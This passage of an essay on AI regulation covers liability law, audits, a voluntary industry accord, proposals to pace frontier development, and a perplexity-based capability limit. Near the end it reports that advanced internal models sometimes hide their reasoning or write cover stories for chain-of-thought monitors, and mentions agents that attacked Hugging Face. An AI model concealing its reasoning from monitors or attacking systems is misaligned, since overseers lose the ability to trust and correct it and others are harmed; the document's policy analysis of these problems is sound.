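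The proposal has a practical weakness in lending. A lender can't calculate the first two columns of the table unless it grants loans to a few randomly chosen applicants it had refused, so a lender that would rather not know the figures has an easy excuse. A regulator might have to require these random loans as well as the figures.

Cofone and Strandburg accept that disclosure can also reduce innovation, because a company may invest less in a method that rivals can copy. They add that rivals can innovate by building on what they learn. Which effect is larger probably varies by industry, but the objection is weak against disclosures made only to a court or limited to error rates.

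### Auditors and courts

None of this makes a company pay for the harm its system does. A new EU directive on product liability, which treats software as a product, makes that more likely for products sold from 9 December 2026. Courts must presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely and the case's technical complexity would make proving it excessively difficult. Under the older rules, opacity tended to protect the manufacturer because nobody could show what had gone wrong. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it might help a patient whose scan a program misread, but it does not help the refused applicant.

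American lawmakers have relied more on audits. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic backed transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The Illinois bill provides for annual audits from 2028. By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough, and he called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

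An independent audit could let a company prove to buyers that it is careful. Yearly audits suit aircraft better than language models, though, because developers replace their models within months, and many of the models an auditor examined would be out of date before the next visit. A yearly visit would still be useful for checking how a company tests its models and whether it follows its own rules.

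On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints much of its text. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they hack other systems, and to give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and a committee of independent board members will receive the reports.

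The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company can presumably choose its own auditor and method. Trump described the approach as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The accord's text says that turning the steps into law later may make sense.

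The companies promise that their technology will behave as intended, but their promises barely address opacity. An auditor could confirm that the monitoring works without anyone knowing why a model gives the answers it does. That may be enough for hacking, because a company can detect a break-in without explaining it, but the monitoring would not detect a hidden pattern like the asthma rule.

Small companies complain that such rules favour large ones, which can afford the lawyers and auditors. California and New York try to avoid this problem by applying their laws only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether this frees them from the burden. One plausible reason is that large customers may ask every supplier for the same paperwork. Private rules are worse for outsiders. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan,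 2026) describes an August White House meeting between the government and the big AI companies on how to regulate frontier models. Smaller labs were unhappy that they couldn't read the result.

### Promising to slow down together

If every rival has to wait, each company loses fewer customers by waiting, so the best delay in the release-timing formula becomes longer. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, examined how developers could stop together if one of them found dangerous capabilities in a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants them to slow down before that happens. He argues that AI capabilities are improving too fast for efforts to prevent harm to keep up, and that commercial incentives can make the danger worse.

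The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan. First, each frontier developer gives a permanent team of outside evaluators employee-level access, so that they can examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei isn't asking anyone to stop training, but he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to test their models, align them with human values and learn to interpret them.

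The evaluators are the most practical part. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because competitors might not pause, and an evaluator inside each company would make it much harder for any of them to cheat. OpenAI has said it will let them in too. An evaluator can verify a company's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it said it ran, but nobody can yet verify that a model contains no dangerous patterns.

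Competition law is an obstacle to the second step, because it exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Amodei presents his five central elements as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption, which would override state laws. Zvi still finds Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". He adds that the company draws others into the race by competing, even if it also sets them a good example.

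Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the incentives and asks why an AI company should be the one to fix them. Anthropic was ahead when the essay came out and was preparing to sell its shares. A general slowdown would benefit a company in that position because it might preserve the company's lead. That is a good reason to have a legislature set the terms of the plan, though not a reason to reject it.

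### A limit tied to understanding

"Slower" is hard to enforce unless someone can measure speed. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a language model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

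log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ]

Suppose the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, so the log-perplexity is 2.30/3, or 0.77. A perfect model would have a log-perplexity of 0. Raising e to the power 0.77 gives 2.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

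*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports OpenAI's own scores, measured on text from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. The Microsoft figure is from *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (HeadTopics, 2026). The last column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices |
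|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began to resolve open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. They would agree in advance on what they had to achieve before crossing it. He worries that AI could help find much better training methods as early as 2027, and that monitoring would fall behind. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the range in the table's last row is an extrapolation, not the proposed limit. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*,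 Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

Of these instruments, only this one would delay a company's next model until models in general were better understood. It would also restrict the leading company first, because the others could keep improving until they reached the same limit. That makes it harder to dismiss as a way for the leading company to protect its lead.

Perplexity may not be the right thing to limit. Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses, quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. The most serious is that learning to reason at length makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi (2026) finds little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress. If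 developers agreed to such a limit now, they would have a strong incentive to focus on kinds of training that don't lower perplexity.

Equal steps on the scale may also mean very different things. The score can't reach 0, because some of the text is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal step from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. There is also no obvious place to put the limit, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published the graph.

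The measure still has informed supporters. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural one to track and limit. One of her colleagues, speaking personally, isn't sure it's the right measure but thinks it's much better than limiting computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computers.

Somebody also has to check the scores. Developers train and test on different data, and Microsoft's AI chief warns that their figures aren't directly comparable. Microsoft seems to have got round this by running its own model on OpenAI's test data, but that may be hard to do routinely. A company that has the test text could train on it, which would lower its score without making the model more capable. Even without training on it, a company that wanted a high score to stay under the limit could submit a weaker version of its model. Pachocki relies on developers being open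 with their figures. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be an obvious way to check them, because they could hold the test text themselves and see which model was tested.

The condition for crossing the limit is harder to define than the limit itself. Pachocki's example of a condition is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. A successor is needed because, according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for observers. But researchers can't yet agree on what fraction of a network's neurons they can read, or even on what counts as reading one. Companies with a finished model held back by the limit would be tempted to accept a loose definition of success.

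### Rivals who stay out

An agreement of this kind is worth less to its members if a strong competitor refuses to join. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but that Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Elon Musk's support was also limited. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thinks research itself is unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. That would protect customers from faulty products but would not prevent accidents inside the laboratories. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had not been released.

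AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. It defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, so one country can do it alone. Alberto thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up, in which case American rules would cover most of the race for now. How long those rules could hold the leaders back depends on the size of their lead. Amodei accepts this constraint and says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wants tighter controls on advanced chips and better protection against model theft, partly to allow a longer wait.
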